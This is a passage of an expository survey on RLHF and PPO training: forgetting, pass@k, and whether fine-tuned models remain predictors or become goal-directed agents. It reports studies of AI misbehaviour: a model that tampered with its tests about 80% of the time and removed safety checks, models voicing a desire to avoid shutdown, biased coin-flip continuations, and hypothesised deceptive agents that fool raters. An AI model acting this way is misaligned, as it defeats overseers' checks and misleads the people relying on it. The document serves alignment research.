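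They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training on a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point. They model training as repeatedly filtering the policy's samples and refitting the policy to what remains. Ordinary gradient steps can end further away. In the earlier softmax example, two correct answers started at 40% and 20%, and the first was about 23 times as probable as the second once accuracy reached 99.9%. That policy is about 0.77 nats from its start, while the closest correct policy, which keeps the ratio at 2 to 1, is 0.51 nats away. A policy that always gives the rarer correct answer is 1.61 nats away. So on-policy training tends to stay close to its starting point, but it doesn't reliably reach the closest correct policy.

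The rule linking KL to forgetting is less certain than the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that this link did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should damage old skills, and that the rule is untested on the largest models.

Neither study used a learned reward model. With a right-or-wrong reward, the updates stop once every sampled answer is correct, because every advantage is then zero. A learned reward model can nearly always score one answer above another, so PPO can keep changing the policy long after the answers have stopped improving. Sampling from the current model should still help keep it close to the starting model at first. But InstructGPT got worse on several benchmarks under PPO with a KL penalty, so on-policy training does not guarantee that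 a model keeps its existing abilities.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Keeping old abilities is a different matter from gaining new ones. Researchers often study the latter with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, p is unknown, so evaluators generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of k would include at least one of them:

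pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 45%.

A trained model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but worse with many attempts (large k). Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. The base model solves an easy problem in 70% of attempts and a hard one in 5%. Training raises the success rate to 98% on the easy problems and to 50% on 20 of the hard ones, but the model can no longer solve the other 20.

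| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 69% |
| 4 | 67% | 79% |
| 16 | 82% | 80% |
| 64 | 98% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, base models outperform models trained with verifiable rewards when both get many attempts. One interpretation is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do without adding new abilities.

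Karouzos and colleagues' own data on Olmo 3 fit the first half of that interpretation. On GSM8K, every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts, despite the wide differences in first-attempt accuracy described earlier. The models with lower first-attempt accuracy could therefore solve nearly all the problems, but less reliably. But GSM8K is easy for these models, so it can't show whether training would have helped with problems the base model almost never solves.

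With a right-or-wrong reward, the target distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). This raises p on every problem where it was between 0 and 1, and so raises pass@k for every k. A policy that reached its target on the test problems could not fall behind its reference model at any number of attempts, so the reversal must come from how training proceeds, what the network can represent, or how well training carries over to new problems. *Beyond Mode Collapse* offers some support for the training method as the cause, since adding a term to GRPO that spreads probability over several good solutions raised the quality of its answers on hard optimisation puzzles from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal standard.

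A large k can also inflate the score of a model that guesses. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, random guessing finds it within 64 attempts 47% of the time. A base model with more varied output makes a wider range of guesses, so checking only the final answer can overstate what it can work out.

### Longer training and the meaning of "new"

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from longer runs. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its developers reported in 2025 that the model beat the starting model across a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the ProRL model's weights were unchanged, compared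 with 46% to 54% for three other models trained from the same starting model on mathematics or code alone.

ProRL doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues. It started from a model already trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, not from a base model, and it used a wider range of tasks. A model could stop improving after a short run on one subject and still keep improving when trained on a broader set.

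The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle a base model can solve any problem with enough attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts and would probably fail 64 times in a row. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it solves the problem 35% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it now regularly solves a problem that it would have seemed unable to solve before. The policy gets no direct signal about answers it never samples, and practice on easier problems also gets around this limit.

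Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks. PPO against a reward model should also make good habits more reliable, since the sampling and the update work in the same way, but the guarantee about pass@k does not carry over. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, and the reward model scores the other 70%, which are wrong but convincing, 0.5 higher than the correct ones. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives correct solutions a probability of only 0.3%, and the chance of finding one in 16 attempts falls from 99.7% to about 4.5%. With a learned reward model, losing a correct solution can therefore be what the training target requires, rather than a failure to reach the target, as it would be with an automatic check.

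## Whether the fine-tuned model is still a predictor

A pretrained model predicts how a document will continue. After PPO it still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but researchers disagree about how to interpret those probabilities. The model may still be predicting text, but now assuming that raters would like it. Or it may have learned to pursue a goal and to choose words for their effects. A model of each kind could give the same answers to every training prompt and still behave differently in situations that training never covered.

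### Reward as a condition on text

A prompt conditions a base model's predictions. If a document opens like a medical journal article, the model continues it as such articles usually continue. Hubinger and colleagues regard fine-tuning as another way to condition the model. A prompt can only fix particular words, but a reward can depend on a property of the whole text, such as whether it answers a question politely. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF produces a predictive model of the pretrained distribution conditioned on one such property. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

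Whether the fine-tuned model is still a predictor affects which safety measures could work. If it is, developers can look for a condition under which the author it predicts is trustworthy. If training has produced an agent with its own objective, a different condition may change what the model writes without changing that objective.

The formula for π* fits the hypothesis best when the reward is pass or fail. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers pass a check and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. At β = 0.1, 99.96% of the target's answers pass, and the passing answers keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the target is almost exactly the reference distribution conditioned on passing.

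Other rewards don't correspond to such a clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The matching condition might be that the world is more beautiful than usual, that the images suit one rater's taste, or that their maker is trying to flatter the rater. A reward for helpfulness is similarly ambiguous, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful can write text that scores equally well. The researchers suggest asking people how likely a text is to have some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they would at least bound the reward, which limits how far the target can move from the reference model.

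### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes a policy's outputs, and many different computations can produce the same outputs. It also fits any policy that gives every possible answer some probability, because such a policy is the exact optimum for the reward that DPO's formula assigns to it. A policy that planned how to deceive its raters would also count as a Bayesian posterior in this sense. The conditioning hypothesis therefore needs the further premise that the network approaches π* by keeping its ability to predict and changing only what it predicts.

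The reference model's distribution also differs from that of human writing, because maximum-likelihood training leaves some probability on text that no person would write. Suppose such text makes up 0.1% of the model's samples, and a reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies the odds of such text by about 22,000, which raises its share to 96%. The target is a correct update of the reference model's distribution, but it consists mostly of that model's prediction errors, so conditioning the distribution of human writing could not produce it.

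Training may also fail to reach its target distribution. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for two numbers, it ended up producing only one of them in most runs, whereas conditioning on a valid answer would have kept both. Hubinger and colleagues take mode collapse as a hint that fine-tuned models may depart from the Bayesian ideal in other, more worrying ways. Collapse alone is weak evidence for that, because a small β can make the target distribution itself narrow.

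Hubinger and colleagues also consider what happens when developers limit the KL divergence by stopping early instead of adding a penalty. The proof by Korbak and colleagues doesn't cover that case. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve true quality over early stopping. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice may not matter much, but they point out that the hypothesis concerns how a model generalises, which a quality score does not measure. The penalised policies earned higher proxy scores than the early-stopped ones at the same KL divergence, so they must have learned something different.

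The loss of calibration doesn't count against the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, because a model can correctly predict that 99% of highly rated answers to a question are "yes" even when "yes" is right only 70% of the time.

### Narrow output as a safety advantage

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that lost variety could make a model safer. They want to use models to predict what people would write, for example while doing AI safety research, and a model that often writes things no human would could be a serious problem for this use. They argue that RLHF resembles minimizing the reverse KL divergence to the human distribution, provided that human approval measures how likely a person would be to write the text. A model trained this way might leave out much of what people say, but it would rarely write something no person would.

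The proviso is hard to accept. People may approve of an essay more polished than anyone would write, and they disapprove of much ordinary human writing. In the objective developers use, the reverse KL is also measured against the reference model, which already includes the inhuman text, so only the reward can remove it. In the example above, scoring that text 1 point lower than everything else would cut its share from 0.1% to about one in 22 million. Narrowing therefore helps if the reward model gives inhuman text low scores, but does harm if it gives such text high ones.

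### How a predictor could become an agent

People plan, so a model that predicts their writing well probably has some machinery for modelling plans. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways RLHF could turn that machinery into an agent.

The first assumes that what a network learns depends heavily on what it learned before. At the start of RLHF, the model predicts what a helpful character would write. PPO then trains only on answers to a limited set of prompts, so the network no longer needs to predict the rest of the corpus. Training might remove the rest of the simulation but keep the character's planning, which would then choose the model's words directly.

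The second assumption is that training finds the simplest network that fits, whatever the starting point. A prompt supplies its condition as input, but after RLHF the network has to store the condition in its weights. A full description of the right kind of helpful assistant might be long, so it might be simpler to store a short, different goal along with the ability to work out what raters want and provide it for as long as training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a deceptive agent. They consider the conditioning hypothesis more likely under the first assumption, because RLHF then at least starts from a predictor. For that case, they suggest adding a KL penalty or mixing in pretraining text, as InstructGPT did for other reasons, so that the model must stay able to predict text in general.

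The reward objective alone doesn't imply either route. The evidence on forgetting suggests that on-policy training preserves much of a model's earlier ability, which is some evidence against the predictor being replaced entirely. It doesn't rule out a small change that repurposes existing planning machinery.

In pretraining, the model gains nothing by making later text easier to predict. PPO, however, gives an early token credit for the reward at the end of the answer, so it favours choosing words for their consequences. In ordinary RLHF, those consequences end with the answer, so a model that planned across conversations would have to generalise beyond anything the advantage calculation had directly rewarded.

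### Reward as selection and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, that we can't infer that a model wants reward from the fact that it was trained to maximise it. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one. Given that choice, a coding model of this kind would change its recorded score rather than fix the program.

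The PPO update supports the distinction, because the reward only weights the updates and is never an input to the policy. Training strengthens whatever computation produced a well-scored answer, whether that was checking arithmetic, predicting how a good writer would continue, or working out what the rater would like.

Turner's argument refutes the claim that reward training must produce a reward optimiser, but it doesn't show that such training never will. The argument is weaker for language models than for networks that start reward training from random weights, because pretraining data includes text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning. A pretrained model may occasionally generate reasoning about what a grader will accept. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, PPO reinforces it along with the answer.

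*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that rival theories of AI motivation are all credible because the kind of system each describes would score well in training. Some researchers expect AI systems to seek reward, others expect a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The essay uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result, even one as modest as closing a bracket in a line of code, whatever the mechanism inside the network. In this sense, a model could work by prediction and still have motivations.

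Training may do little to distinguish a policy that predicts text from one that pursues a goal. Suppose a coding task has 1,000 training problems, and the automatic tests are sound for 990 of them but can accept wrong programs on the other 10. One policy predicts what a competent programmer would write, another optimizes for programs that work, and a third optimizes for passing the tests. On the 990 sound problems, all three can write the same programs and earn the same reward, so PPO gives them the same updates. On the other 10, the third policy has an advantage if it finds the exploits.

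Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to take the third possibility seriously. Reward is a simple goal, and a model that pursues it can aim for a high score directly, whereas a model with an unrelated long-term goal would have to work out that scoring well now serves that goal later. This argument depends on a preference for simple explanations of behaviour, and it leaves open whether seeking reward is simpler for a pretrained network than imitating a helpful person, which the network can already do.

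### Characters, masks and coin flips

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a looser version of the conditioning view. They work at Anthropic and base much of their case on its Claude models. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character can have goals even if the network that simulates it has none.

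Views differ on how much of a fine-tuned model's behavior can be explained as simulating a character. On the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the Assistant, the character being simulated. On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view adds a simple router that chooses between characters. For example, suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a character who knows about them and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads the user, although no character in it is lying.

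Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from characters. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a character is an easy way for the model to fit the training, since developers mostly reward conduct that a helpful person could plausibly show. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour without a character, as when networks that started from random weights learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human games. More reinforcement learning might therefore make characters a less complete explanation of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

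If a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, it should continue ordinary documents much as its base model would, and it often does. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file from a programming notebook. A model pursuing one goal everywhere would have had no obvious reason to do this.

A second test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it tends to avoid. They cut the user's message off just before the outcome and had the model continue it. A good predictor should give heads and tails about equal probability. In one example, the model gave 88% to the side that led to its preferred task and 1% to the other. The bias persisted across 50 variants that changed the tasks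 and swapped the sides, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict view, on which fine-tuning is only conditioning, is probably too strong. They also cite internal features that appear only in post-trained models, although in one study these were less than 1% of all features. The looser view can still explain the coin flips if the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, or if the model has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would want. But a network with preferences of its own would also produce this result, so the test is evidence against a pure predictor but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Because the test compares a base model with a finished assistant, it also doesn't show which stage of post-training caused the bias.

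### How rewarded conduct spreads

The best-known early evidence for the worry about agents came from RLHF with a learned reward model. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. More RLHF made models express stronger political views and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. This result fits both interpretations, because a model that had acquired goals might object to shutdown, and so might a realistic character that a predictor had learned to imitate. Larger models also expressed more interest in acquiring resources and preserving their goals, so reward training wasn't the only influence. The tests recorded what models said about shutdown, which is weak evidence of what they would do to prevent it.

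Later experiments changed what training rewarded and then examined unrelated behaviour. Other researchers had found that a model trained with SFT to write insecure code may also begin to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. The OpenAI team trained the reasoning model o3-mini using a language model as grader, prompted to reward either insecure code or wrong answers on health, law or car maintenance. Control models were rewarded for accurate answers. The team then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

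The table compares these runs with two others from the same paper.

| Model | What training rewarded | Source of the reward | Result on the 44 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Bad advice or insecure code | Prompted language model | Significant misalignment in many of the domains |
| o3-mini | Passing programming tests, which it learned to cheat | Grader that missed altered tests | 0% |
| GPT-4o, "helpful-only" version | Answering every request, including harmful ones | Reward model | 7%, in a few narrow areas |

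The conditioning view would predict the bad-advice result, because an author who gives harmful advice is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. Seeking only the grader's approval would explain wrong answers about cars, but it would not clearly explain why the model suggests crimes unprompted in other contexts. Since a score carries so little information, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because pretraining has already built a representation of it. Some of the trained models also described themselves in their written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

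The team found more direct support inside GPT-4o after training it on bad advice with SFT. They searched 2.1 million features of the network's activity, extracted using pretraining text, for those that grew stronger after fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The finding shows how narrow training can spread, but because these models learned by imitation, it doesn't show that reward training always spreads in the same way.

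Marks and colleagues report that SFT on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. This result also supports the conditioning view, because the requested code is evidence that its author follows instructions. A theory of reinforced habits can explain the result too, if the model ties the habit to the request, but the conditioning view predicts it more directly.

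Cheating on tests is closer to what happens by accident in real training. By the end of training, the cheating o3-mini tampered with the tests or otherwise gamed them about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to. Both scored 0% on the 44 questions. On narrower evaluations, the cheating model more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have and removed safety checks that blocked an assigned objective. It showed no comparable increase in inventing facts about events after its training data ended. The increases fit the conditioning view, under which we would expect some general dishonesty. They also fit a model that had learned to do whatever a careless grader would accept, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

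The starting model mattered more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version when graders rewarded bad answers. Safety training made no meaningful difference when GPT-4o learned from fixed examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that on-policy methods, which train on the model's own outputs, depend more on what the model already does.

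Of the three runs in the table, the helpful-only GPT-4o is the closest to RLHF. OpenAI removed refusals from its training data and then trained it against a reward model to answer every query. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems, and most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. Its training had rewarded answering requests for such material, but these users hadn't asked for it. The harmful answers were close to what training had covered, which looks more like habits carrying over to similar prompts than a malicious character or a general pursuit of reward. The 7% reflects the filtered data as well as the reward training, so it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed.
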